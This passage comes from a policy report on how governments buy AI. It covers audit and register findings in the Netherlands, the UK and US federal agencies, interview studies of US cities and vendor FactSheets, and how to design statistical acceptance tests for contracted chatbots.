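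The case is also a poor guide to what happens when a buyer wants to add a safeguard. Accepting the Pentagon's clause mainly required Anthropic to delete two prohibitions, which needs no engineering. A vendor may have to rebuild its product to meet a city's demand for explanations of individual decisions. But few vendors would object as strongly to explaining a benefits decision as Anthropic did to autonomous weapons.

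Judge Lin blocked the most severe measures, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them and before their full effect was visible. Anthropic's estimate of its losses therefore remains a forecast, and its later revenue growth does not show that it could have withstood the boycott.

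## What audits, registers and contract reviews found

Audit offices, parliamentary committees and researchers have looked at how governments buy and run AI. Few set out to study contract clauses, but their findings give some idea of whether the clauses get into signed contracts and whether buyers use them afterwards.

### The audit of Amsterdam's framework

Amsterdam wrote its clauses years before the EU and GSA did, so it has had the most time to use them. In 2023 the city's audit office, the Rekenkamer Metropool Amsterdam, compared the city's framework of rules and tools for controlling algorithms with 61 relevant risks and examined how the framework had worked for three algorithms. The framework dealt adequately with 49 of the risks, according to the city executive's reply of 10 October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). As written, it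 had gaps in how it dealt with the other 12.

The executive accepted all five of the audit office's recommendations. The office wanted the city to settle on one definition of an algorithm, get a better overview of its algorithms, and add missing entries to its public register. It also asked for more guidance on bias, and for the city to tell residents personally how it uses their data.

Without a shared definition of "algorithm", officials can easily overlook the procurement clauses. For example, a purchasing officer who thinks only self-learning software counts could buy rule-based fraud-scoring software without attaching them.

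The executive's reply does not mention vendors, purchased systems or the clauses, so it does not show whether any of the three algorithms came from a vendor or whether the city had ever used its yearly right to audit one. The study examined how the city managed its own algorithms, and a city can have a sound internal framework without using its contract rights.

In its reply, the executive promised that in the first half of 2024 it would work out a method for periodically evaluating algorithms and bring proposals on bias to the city council. By the end of 2024, it would analyse how to inform residents personally about each existing algorithm. It also planned to require its own approval for high-risk algorithms.

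### Audits and registers in other Dutch cities

Utrecht's audit office reported in December 2025 that the city had rules for using algorithms responsibly but that employees did not always apply them (Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025)). As a result, it was not always clear whether the city had done enough to reduce the risks. Contract clauses depend on the same employees, who have to request the vendor's documents, read them and decide when to order an audit.

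Registers can be a badly incomplete record of which systems a city has bought. Rotterdam's register listed eight high-risk and 12 low-risk algorithms when the city's audit office identified more than 60, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI (deel 2)*. Some of the difference may come from how each defined an algorithm, but a researcher who relied on the register would still have missed about two-thirds of the systems the auditors found. Most municipalities had published no entries in the national register at that point, though around 90 had.

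The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) used the country's open-government law to request impact assessments of algorithms from the ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam. Eight missed the legal deadline for a decision, though a late reply does not prove that a city lacks the assessments. The group also searched public documents, the national register and news reports, and concluded that the cities provide too little information about their algorithms. It did not request contracts, so its study cannot show how many vendors had signed Amsterdam's clauses.

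The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, tested nine algorithms used by government organisations in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Two of the organisations that fell short had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms to contractors without agreeing on who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly. In October 2022 the state secretary answered questions that parliament's digital affairs committee had asked about the report (Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022)).

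An audit right and a duty to explain results are meant to solve problems like the passport case. Nine algorithms are too few to show how common such problems are, but they show that a national government could let a contractor run an algorithm without first settling who was responsible for it.

### What British auditors and MPs found

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the UK's central government, surveyed 89 government bodies in autumn 2023 and received 87 replies. According to the NAO's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), 32 of the bodies that replied reported a total of 74 AI systems in use. They had developed 29 of the systems with commercial suppliers or other partners outside the public sector and bought another five off the shelf. Contracts could therefore affect at least these 34 systems, nearly half of the total.

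Few of the 32 bodies were well equipped to check on a vendor. Fifteen kept no register of the AI they used. Eight said they always or usually complied with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which was then voluntary, and 12 said they never did. Of all 87 bodies surveyed, only 26 had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI. The NAO did not verify these answers, and its survey excluded councils, schools and the NHS.

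Only 26% of the bodies said that central help with procuring AI was very important, the lowest figure for any of the 11 kinds of support in the survey. But 70% said the same about help with legal questions, including who is liable for AI. A standard contract clause can settle part of the liability question, so they may have wanted clauses more than the 26% figure suggests.

The NAO recommended that the government review how it gets independent technical assurance for the AI it buys. A year later, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised slow progress on transparency, noting that the government had published only 33 records under the standard by January 2025.

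The number has since grown almost fourfold. Clark's parliamentary answer *Public Sector* (2025) put it at over 70 in July. It had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Murray's answer under the same heading (2025) gave "over 36" in late November, which does not fit the other figures. Murray may have used an old count, or a count of organisations instead of records. The filter on the government's register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed 37 organisations in mid-2026.

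Much of the increase probably came from a deadline the government set itself. It had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified as of March that year, and it did. The promise did not cover tools that departments adopted later, or the public bodies attached to those departments. Only nine of the 37 organisations are councils, for which the standard is not mandatory.

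According to Murray, vendors must supply enough information for these records, subject to exemptions for commercially sensitive material. Any such duty would have to come from the vendor's contract. A completed record is some evidence that the vendor cooperated, at least where an outside company built the tool. It does not show whether the department needed a contract term to get the information, or whether anyone tested what the vendor wrote.

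The Public Accounts Committee heard that a few large companies dominate the AI market and that government purchasing methods suit it poorly. The committee asked the government to explain publicly how its planned framework for buying AI would use the state's spending power. In May 2026 the science department told the committee that most of its deadlines had moved from early 2026 to autumn or later, and acknowledged that the framework was complex (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026)).

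In slides about technology suppliers, the National Audit Office (NAO, 2025) also criticised the government for giving too little attention to a supplier's value after awarding a contract, and for lacking staff who can act as an informed customer. The committee found that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, which helps explain these problems. Neither body counted how many AI contracts contain an audit right. The NAO plans to publish a study of innovation in government procurement in spring 2027.

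### Thirteen US federal purchases

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration. GAO analysed 44 contracts and other agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. For several purchases, officials identified a missing or outdated term and described the problems it had caused.

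| Purchase | Weakness in the contract | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, which finds possible military targets in images | No clear requirements in the early contracts | Officials could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables |
| A tool that helps write disaster plans | No terms on testing after award | The agency could not make the vendor test and improve the tool |
| A tool that assesses disaster damage from aerial images | Some data rights missing | The agency could not share the results with state and federal partners |
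| Software that helps assess veterans' benefit claims | Outdated standard security terms | Officials began writing stronger ones |

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, bought both disaster tools. It used an existing contract for the planning tool because a new one would have taken too long. This limited the AI terms it could add and left it without a right it later wanted. FEMA had stopped using both tools by February 2026, though GAO does not attribute this to the missing terms.

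Maven is the GAO study's best evidence that contract wording matters. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven, found that it could not enforce requirements its contracts did not include. It then wrote more specific data rights terms into later contracts, and it is adding measures of model performance before it awards the next ones. This account comes from the agency's own officials, and GAO does not report whether vendors delivered better models as a result. The case does show how a buyer can correct weak terms in its next contract, because it has leverage again before the award.

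Most of what agencies learned stayed with the people involved. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model did not reliably distinguish types of dwellings, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They gave the vendor feedback but did not document it, and FEMA later kept the vendor for another 12 months. None of the four agencies required officials to collect such lessons systematically. All four agreed to change this, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

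Officials also told GAO that they had each worked out how to buy AI on their own and that vetted contract terms would be useful. Testing is harder to standardise. Officials at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet, so even a well-drafted testing clause needs measures specific to the system being bought.

GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so its findings cannot be generalized to all federal AI contracts. The contracts also predate the GSA clause and M-25-22, the 2025 White House memorandum on buying AI, so they cannot show whether those rules work.

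GAO's search for cases also revealed problems with the federal inventories, in which most agencies must list their uses of AI. GAO had to ask officials whether the uses it picked from the inventories and news reports involved a contract. One of the nine civilian purchases was not in the public inventory. The Defense Department, by far the largest buyer, does not have to publish an inventory. GAO picked its defense cases with the help of a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. A count of vendor-supplied systems based on the public inventories would therefore miss some and could misclassify others.

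An inventory can also miss AI that the agency never asked for. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot unprompted. GAO warns that such vendor-led purchases may lack AI terms, which can expose agencies to unexpected costs and to models that become less reliable over time.

### Contracts obtained through records requests

Researchers outside government have used public records laws to obtain the documents themselves. In an early attempt, published as *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the American law professors Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive programs. In almost every case, they did not receive enough to judge how the program worked or whether it was fair. Vendors' trade secrecy claims were one obstacle, but a larger one was that many agencies had never created or obtained the records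 that would have answered the questions. An agency cannot release records it does not have, but its contract can require the vendor to supply them.

For *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sent similar requests on a larger scale, to state and local agencies in 27 states and the District of Columbia. It also searched state contract databases, interviewed agency employees and corresponded with legal aid organisations. EPIC found 621 contracts for AI or automated decision-making, with a possible total value of more than $720 million. The vendors included Deloitte, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. EPIC concluded that agencies had bought the systems without meaningful public input or oversight.

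Kim and Kesari calculated that the ten largest vendors in EPIC's data accounted for over $715 million in potential value. If the two totals measure the same thing, those ten companies held nearly all of that value. A clause that states got into those companies' contracts would then cover most of the market that EPIC found.

EPIC's collection is large but incomplete. Kim and Kesari later identified more than 1,000 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah alone. Some of these may be newer than EPIC's data, and the two projects may define AI differently, but any such total is best read as a minimum.

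Kim and Kesari's review is the closest thing to a count of AI clauses in signed American contracts. Its percentages are shares of 3,771 provisions, but they also give an upper limit on how many of the 215 contracts contain each type of term, because each of those contracts must have at least one provision of that type.

| Type of provision | Share of provisions | Approximate number | Most contracts that could contain one |
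|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, including audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 | 200 of 215 (93%) |
| Cybersecurity, including encryption and breach notices | 3.0% | 113 | 113 of 215 (53%) |
| Fairness and accountability, including bias tests | 2.4% | 91 | 91 of 215 (42%) |

At least 124 of the 215 contracts (58%) therefore had no provision on fairness or accountability. The true figure is probably higher, because a contract that deals with bias is likely to do so in more than one provision. The count of transparency provisions doesn't give a useful limit, because the 200 provisions could be spread across nearly every contract or, at five per contract, appear in only 40.

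The transparency category also includes ordinary reporting duties, and an audit right in a government contract may cover only invoices. A welfare office with only that right could check what it paid for its fraud tool but not how the tool scores claimants. On the other hand, some contracts may rely on a state's general terms to cover security or discrimination, and a review of the contract alone could miss those terms. Omissions in Utah's contracts matter most because Utah started many of the agreements that other states then adopted.

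Even a perfect count of contract clauses would show only what vendors promised, not whether they ran the bias tests or whether anyone at the agency asked to see the results.

### Remedies in practice

Enforcement would be the clearest sign that a buyer takes its AI clauses seriously, but GAO describes no agency among its 13 cases that ordered an audit, found a breach and then withheld payment or terminated the contract. These agencies dealt with disappointing products in other ways. The sample is too small to show how often such enforcement happens elsewhere.

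In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, before it had entered production. The tool did not improve on existing ones enough to justify the extra cost. Any customer can stop using a product for that reason, with or without an AI clause. The Army used its leverage before agreeing to a license, when it turned down a proposal for targeting software for its new combat vehicles. The software would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet.

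Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and its contract gave the state little to enforce. A class action over the accusations ended in a $20 million settlement. In 2022 the state replaced the system with one from Deloitte, under a ten-year contract worth about $78 million. According to Kim and Kesari, governments often react to a failed AI project by signing a longer contract, sometimes with a more established and more expensive vendor. If vendors as a group can expect a larger contract after a failure, the threat of termination deters them less, even though the vendor that failed loses the work.

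Enforcement can also leave little public trace. A vendor that quietly fixes a breach within the time allowed will not appear in a court case or a news report. People outside the contract therefore may not know whether an audit clause is working well or going unused, since registers and contract texts would look the same in both cases.

Amsterdam's clauses require the city to pay the auditor, so an audit by an outside firm should produce an invoice as well as a report. A records request for both would show how often Amsterdam has checked its vendors, and the reports would show what it told them to fix.

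## Interviews and vendor disclosures in US local government

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their partners interviewed US officials and AI vendors for two studies, one on how cities buy AI and one on what vendors write when a government gives them a standard form to fill in. Interviewees can describe details that audit reports seldom include, such as a question a vendor refused to answer or a chatbot subscription an employee charged to a city credit card.

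### Interviews in seven cities

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Most of the employees worked in IT or innovation departments, and the rest included purchasing specialists and a human resources manager. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them, mainly to check what the interviewees had said.

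Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, so they got nearly all of their AI from outside. Three had already changed their purchasing practices for AI. Several were running their first AI tender or risk assessment during the study.

The researchers started with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. They invited eight cities in all, and only one declined. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three for cities with fewer than 200,000, so the sample leans towards places with more staff and probably more interest in the subject. The researchers did not interview vendors, so every account of a refusal comes from a buyer. Interviews like these can show that something happens and how it happens, but they can't show how often.

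After the interviews, the researchers sent participants educational material. They write that the conversations often led a city to join a network of other governments or revise its purchasing rules.

### AI that arrives without a negotiation

The interviewees described formal city tenders as having much the same stages as the welfare office would go through. In one city, ten evaluators scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. A city can add AI clauses during this process, but many AI tools never go through it.

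| Route into the city | Example | Why a special AI clause does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing card | An employee subscribes to a chatbot that costs less than the city's threshold for a tender | The employee accepts the vendor's online terms |
| Free tool or donation | An employee signs up for a free transcription service | The same, and the purchasing department may have no record of it |
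| Another government's contract | A city "piggybacks" on a deal that another government negotiated | The city often takes the existing terms as they are |
| Update to existing software | A vendor adds an AI assistant to an office program | The old contract stays in force |

One procurement director explained to the researchers that cost thresholds sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure of risk. This works well for simple goods like pencils but badly for AI, because a free tool can do as much damage as an expensive one. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool without a proper system for consent to data collection. The tool could have exposed residents' information or confidential government business, and the vendor could have used the recordings to improve its models.

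Cities differed in how much they let through without central review. One centrally reviewed anything that involved a company, including gifts, and tied it to a contract. In another, departments could spend up to tens of thousands of dollars with little oversight, and the central IT office often learned of purchases only afterwards. One employee believed the city had never bought any AI, while colleagues said it had.

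Existing contracts were a particular problem because cities often depended on the software. Six interviewees described struggling to switch off AI features in programs they could not do without. Cities with an alternative had an easier time, and one stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. GAO found that AI also entered federal agencies through existing contracts.

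Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI without a formal tender. That may be true, but 19 interviews cannot establish the share, which also depends on what one counts. Counting acquisitions gives a free chatbot account the same weight as a citywide policing system. Formal purchases would matter much more if one counted money or effects on residents. The welfare office's fraud tool, for example, would almost certainly cost too much for a purchasing card, though the office might still buy it through another government's contract.

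Three of the cities dealt with the gap by setting up an AI review separate from the tender. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a support ticket, and IT specialists assess the risk. One reviewer said a low-risk request could get approval by the next day, while a system that affects safety or rights gets a full assessment. In one city, the review ran inside an online system that handled all purchases, and staff were fairly confident they would catch any AI purchases. Most of the other cities had no such central system.

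California uses a contract term to identify AI that vendors add through updates. The California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP* requires a contractor to notify the state in writing if it delivers generative AI that it has not previously reported, and to complete the state's disclosure form immediately. The duty extends to unreported AI that the contractor or another company uses to produce the work, if it materially affects the system's functions, the state's risk or performance of the contract. The state's guidance for contract managers, *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology*, adds that the agency's chief information officer must assess the risk before the change goes ahead. These terms largely fix the weakness of a form that bidders complete only once, but they don't cover free tools for which the state has signed no contract.

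### What vendors refused

The interviewees told many more stories about uncooperative vendors than about helpful ones. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to answer questions in a tender or complete a disclosure form. They commonly denied access to model weights and training datasets. For more specific requests, the study identifies which interviewees reported a problem:

| What the city wanted | Interviewees who reported that the vendor did not provide it |
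|---|---|
| Accuracy figures for separate groups, such as demographic groups | 3 |
| Access to data the system had collected on employees or residents | 3 |
| A way to keep the city's data out of AI training | 3 |
| A statement on whether the vendor would train models on the city's data | 2 |
| Information on copyrighted material in the training data | 2 |
| A way to opt out of new AI features | 2 |
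| Adequate training for city staff | 2 |

These figures count people, so two colleagues may have described the same incident. The researchers also did not ask everyone about the same list of refusals, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

Some of these requests are much harder to meet than others. Model weights are often a developer's most valuable asset, and a company that builds on somebody else's model may not have them. But every vendor knows, or can easily find out, whether it trains on its customers' data. Refusing to say protects the vendor's freedom to use the data more than it protects a trade secret.

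Accuracy figures for separate groups are worth pressing the vendor for, because a good overall figure can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose the welfare office's tool wrongly flags 332 of 9,500 correct claims in a year, or 3.5%, which just meets the limit in the office's accuracy annex. Of those 9,500 claims, 1,900 come from people who recently moved to the city. The tool wrongly flags 133 of these, or 7%, compared with 199 of the other 7,600, or 2.6%. Newcomers are therefore wrongly investigated at 2.7 times the rate of everyone else, although the annex allows only 1.25 times. The office can work this out after a year, since staff investigate every flagged claim and learn which flags were wrong, but by then 133 newcomers will have been wrongly investigated. To find out before it buys, the office needs the vendor's figures or a trial on old claims.

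In several accounts, vendors left out basic information until a customer requested it, and sometimes nobody did. One city bought an AI chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give residents false information. A purchasing specialist told the researchers, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Another city discovered, while struggling to reach its vendor, that its contract allowed only five support calls.

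Cities that did get figures often could not interpret them. A privacy manager in a large city said her department asked vendors for a statistic on how well their model fitted the data, but had nobody who could judge whether the answer was good. Vendors usually calculated their figures on their own private datasets, so cities could not use them to compare products. The existing guidance deliberately leaves each city to set acceptable levels. Several interviewees wanted somebody else to set these levels, or an outside body to certify the products.

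### Who could refuse a purchase

The cities that rejected uncooperative vendors differed from those that bought anyway mainly in who had the power to decide. One city's council had adopted a policy requiring an AI review for every purchase. When a vendor told the official in charge, whom the researchers call Rebecca, that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, Rebecca rejected the product. The policy gave Rebecca an argument to use with both colleagues and vendors, since neither could treat the review as a personal preference.

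In other cities, the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. A department that wanted the product could overrule or ignore the specialist who had found the problem. This supports Sanchez-Graells's point that a public buyer has to discipline its own organisation as well as the vendor, though a council can fix the internal problem with a vote.

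Existing rules also affected what cities asked vendors. Staff in cities with a privacy program asked where training data came from and whether people had consented to its use. Staff in cities without privacy or surveillance rules spoke much more favorably about AI for policing and "smart city" sensors.

Timing limited even the officials who had authority. Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled product, and once harm appeared, several interviewees regretted the terms they had agreed to. A short pilot with a right to leave would let a city find some of these problems while it can still choose another vendor.

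Rebecca's refusal kept one product out of one city. The researchers do not report whether the vendor later disclosed the information to win other customers, or whether the lost business mattered to it. The vendor would change the product in response to a refusal only if it expected the next city to refuse too.

Some vendors did cooperate. A company that sold autonomous drones was open about the conditions in which they were less accurate, and the city rewrote its rules to keep them out of those environments. This improved how the city used the drones, although nobody changed the drones themselves. Employees in several cities with new AI rules also praised vendors for being transparent and responsive.

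Vendors cooperated less often after delivery, when they often supplied no performance results. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective, but the vendor neither shared evaluations nor advised on testing, so staff had to invent their own measures. Four interviewees said they evaluated products themselves, while seven thought the vendor should do it. Johnson and colleagues favor testing by the city because a company has little reason to report bad results about its own product, but they concede that many cities lack the staff. A contract can require the vendor to provide the data needed for a test and leave the city, or a firm it hires, to run it.

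### The GovAI Coalition's agreement and FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, the network of public agencies that San José leads, began because of similar refusals. According to *Government AI Coalition*, the coalition's account of its founding, San José asked companies for more information on privacy and data use in 2023, and the companies were hesitant. Staff in other agencies had the same complaint. About 50 agencies joined the first meeting that November, and the coalition published its first templates on 13 March 2024. Kim and Kesari report that in April 2026 San José's council approved the coalition's move to become an independent nonprofit.

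The GovAI Coalition's contract template is the Vendor Agreement, an addendum that an agency can attach to a tender or a purchase contract. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), published by the coalition, describes ten provisions on responsible AI, which cover subjects such as performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and audits. The vendor must also submit an AI FactSheet, the coalition's standard disclosure form, and keep it up to date, so an outdated FactSheet is a breach of contract.

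Most of the seven cities planned to pick individual terms from the coalition's templates instead of adopting them whole. This is a sensible way for a small city to avoid a long negotiation, but it means one can't infer much about a contract's contents from a city's use of the GovAI templates. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, part of a guide to buying AI, lists the Vendor Agreement among several model texts and warns that unrealistic demands on transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. Johnson and colleagues finished their interviews three months after the coalition published the agreement, too early to learn how vendors reacted to it.

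The FactSheet has been easier to study because vendors' completed forms exist. It has 23 open-ended questions. The form borrows heavily from a similar project at IBM Research, according to a footnote in Sacramento County's local copy, *AI FactSheet*. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* requires the vendor to state what data it used to train and test the system, which biases the tool exhibits, under what conditions it performs poorly, and its "current level of performance" on the chosen metrics. Another question is whether a customer can stay on the old model after an update. The questions are good, but the vendor answers each in a blank text box and so decides how much to write.

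Vendors can submit the form to a registry, where agencies browse for products. In return for a listing, a vendor pledges to complete and maintain a FactSheet for every AI system it intends to sell to governments, according to the GovAI Coalition's intake form. The coalition hoped to have 100 FactSheets by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025.

### What vendors wrote in 39 FactSheets

In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Three of the four authors had also worked on the study of the seven cities. To measure how much each form revealed, the researchers used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had also commented on the GSA clause. The rubric scores each subject from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific and substantial information). Two of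 the researchers scored the forms separately and then settled their disagreements.

The vendors did best on what their product was for. Sixteen of the 39 received the top score for describing its intended use and limits. On training data, 22 received the lowest score and ten the middle one, which leaves seven at the top. On evaluation and testing, 22 again received the lowest score. The following answers, some of them shortened, show what the scores mean in practice:

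| Score | Answer on training data | Answer on performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object-detection vendor used its own and commercial datasets, "collected with proprietary methods" | A chatbot shows "high accuracy" in internal tests and customer feedback |
| 2 | A chatbot vendor trained on web pages that its government customers had published | A chatbot scores 79.5% for precise answers, against a target of 90%, with no account of the test |
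| 3 | A writing-tool vendor used a random sample of text from free accounts, with personal details removed | No vendor reached this score |

Twenty-one of the forms contained no performance results. In 18 of these, the vendor named a metric, such as word error rate (how many words a speech-recognition system gets wrong), but gave no figure. A buyer can learn from the metric's name how the product could be tested, but not whether it works.

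The figures in the remaining forms were often of little use. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Others answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. That figure could help a department decide whether a tool is worth its price, but it does not measure whether the reports are accurate. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so agencies could not repeat a test or compare two products on the same material.

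A low score means that an expert reader could not tell from the form whether the product is good or whether the vendor tested it. The coalition's own review mostly checks whether submissions are complete, so a vendor can pass with 23 vague answers.

The vendors in the sample had chosen to take part in a project on responsible AI, so one would expect them to disclose more than other vendors, which makes their low scores more striking. However, large companies may document their products better than the small firms that seem to be common in the coalition. All nine vendors the researchers interviewed came from companies with no more than 200 employees, and one was a one-person business.

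The study has no comparison group. The researchers did not score ordinary sales brochures, so it is impossible to tell whether vendors disclosed more in the FactSheet than they would have anyway. Nor did the researchers compare these public forms with confidential answers, or with answers required by a signed contract. The last comparison would be the most useful for judging contract clauses, since the FactSheets mostly show what vendors disclose when little depends on the quality of the answer. Vendors did face some pressure, because completing a form had become a condition of joining the coalition or selling to its members.

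### Why vendors held back

For the same study, the researchers interviewed the nine vendors and ten public officials. Several vendors worried about public records laws, which let a competitor request documents a company has sent to a government. "Everything's FOIAed," one said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Others saw their prompts, fine-tuning and internal rules as their advantage over rivals, and feared that a competitor could reconstruct the product from a detailed description. Small firms without a legal department were especially cautious.

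Many vendors also lacked the information because they had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4. Some vendors used the FactSheet to mark where their responsibility ended. Several interviewees suggested adding standard answers for common models, so that small companies would not each have to describe the same model.

Vendors also saw the form as an advertisement. The coalition's registry is searchable, and customers may first encounter an unknown company there. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. In completed forms, vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" or offered "tireless, and patient support". Some officials encouraged this approach. For example, a finance specialist in a small city cared only whether the AI solved the city's problem, not how it worked.

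These reasons explain the missing training data better than the missing test results. A vendor that rents a model cannot describe the model's training data, but it can test its finished product on its customers' tasks. An error rate also reveals very little about how a product works, so fear of competitors is a weak reason to leave it out. More likely, the vendor never ran a proper test, or it ran one and the result would not help sales. Few companies would admit either in an interview, and the researchers did not claim to know the vendors' motives.

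Where secrecy is the obstacle, a contract can get more information from vendors than a public form can. Amsterdam's clauses separate what the city may publish from what it may see only for an audit. The FactSheet puts both in one document that vendors expect the public to see, and vendors predictably gave good answers about purpose and poor ones about data. An American city that copied Amsterdam's approach would still have to check whether its state's public records law protects the vendor's information from disclosure.

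### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues think the coalition should keep the FactSheet. They argue that its main value is in starting a conversation, during which an agency and a vendor can build enough trust for fuller disclosure. Even a vague answer gives the agency something to ask about. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and an agency could ask who carries out the review, how many outputs they check and what they do when they find a problem.

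Some interviewees said vendor disclosure had worked. A privacy specialist in a large city described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect the city to use the answer against it. The researchers write that this kind of exchange let the agency and the vendor improve the system, but they do not describe what changed. One vendor also said that companies that share more get better opportunities with state and local governments.

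The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the forms are vague. The supporting evidence comes from people who had already joined the coalition and had reason to value its methods. The researchers did not follow any purchase from a poor FactSheet to a better answer, a changed contract or a rejected product. A conversation also takes staff time and some technical knowledge, and many of the officials in the seven cities lacked both. No conversation takes place when an employee buys a tool with a purchasing card.

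The researchers also had ties to the coalition, since they worked in partnership with its leaders and attended its meetings as volunteers. Even so, they gave it the unwelcome advice not to base its planned quality certification only on FactSheets. They also told local governments not to rely on the forms for technical evaluation, and to combine them with pilots, independent audits and tests of the system. Agencies could also share their experience of particular vendors, which would give a city information that the vendor does not control.

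This conversation is most useful to the welfare office before it signs the contract. Suppose a bidder's FactSheet reports 90% accuracy in internal tests. The office can ask how many claims the bidder tested, how many contained errors, and how many the tool wrongly flagged. If the answers are good, the office can write them into the accuracy annex as required levels. A bidder that believes its figures has little reason to object, so a sudden request to lower them suggests that it doubts them.

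## Testing whether a model behaves as the contract requires

A buyer can enforce a clause about a model's behavior only if there is a test for it. Error rates can be tested with routine statistics, but for words such as "unbiased", the parties first have to agree on what a good result would look like.

### From a clause to a test

Suppose a welfare office buys a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, and the contract allows at most 5% of its answers to be wrong. The office and the vendor still have to settle several details.

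| Decision | What the office might write |
|---|---|
| Behavior | An answer is wrong if it misstates a rule, amount or deadline. Refusing a question within the chatbot's scope also counts. |
| Cases | A random draw from last year's real questions, which the vendor has not seen |
| Grading | Two caseworkers grade each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Sample and cut-off | 200 questions, with at most 10 wrong answers |
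| Tester | The office, using the chatbot as installed, with its filters and instructions |
| Repeats | Before acceptance, after every model change and every six months |

If refusals didn't count as errors, the vendor could lower the error rate by making the chatbot decline hard questions. Drawing the questions at random protects both sides, since the vendor would prefer easy questions and a dissatisfied office could pick hard ones.

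### The risk of a wrong verdict

A cut-off of 10 looks natural because 10 is 5% of 200. But the number of wrong answers in a sample depends partly on luck. If the true error rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance of exactly k errors in n questions is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. The chance of passing is the sum of these terms from 0 to 10 errors:

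P(pass) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(200 − k), for k = 0 to 10, ≈ 0.583

A chatbot that exactly meets the contract passes about 58% of the time, while one with a true error rate of 10% passes 0.8% of the time. The test therefore protects the office much better than it protects the vendor. A vendor that understands this will either ask for a different test or aim for an error rate of about 3%, which passes 96% of the time, and may charge for the extra work.

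| Test | Passes if true rate is 5% | Passes if 7% | Passes if 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, at most 10 errors | 58% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 200 questions, at most 15 errors | 96% | 67% | 14% |
| 400 questions, at most 20 errors | 56% | 7% | 0.02% |
| 400 questions, at most 27 errors | 95% | 47% | 1.5% |

Raising the cut-off to 15 wrong answers moves most of the risk from the vendor to the office, which would then accept one in seven of the chatbots that are wrong twice as often as the contract allows. Doubling the sample doesn't reduce the vendor's risk if the cut-off stays at 5%, but with a cut-off of 27 wrong answers it gives both sides reasonable protection. It also means grading 200 more answers. Even this test can't reliably distinguish a 5% error rate from a 7% one, so the parties should agree on an error rate that should pass and a higher one that should fail, then use those to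 choose the sample size.

Allowing retakes weakens the test. A chatbot with a 7% error rate has a 17% chance of passing the first test in the table, but a 42% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even with new questions each time. Grading mistakes hurt the vendor. If caseworkers wrongly reject 3% of correct answers and catch every real error, a chatbot with a 5% error rate will appear to have a 7.9% error rate.

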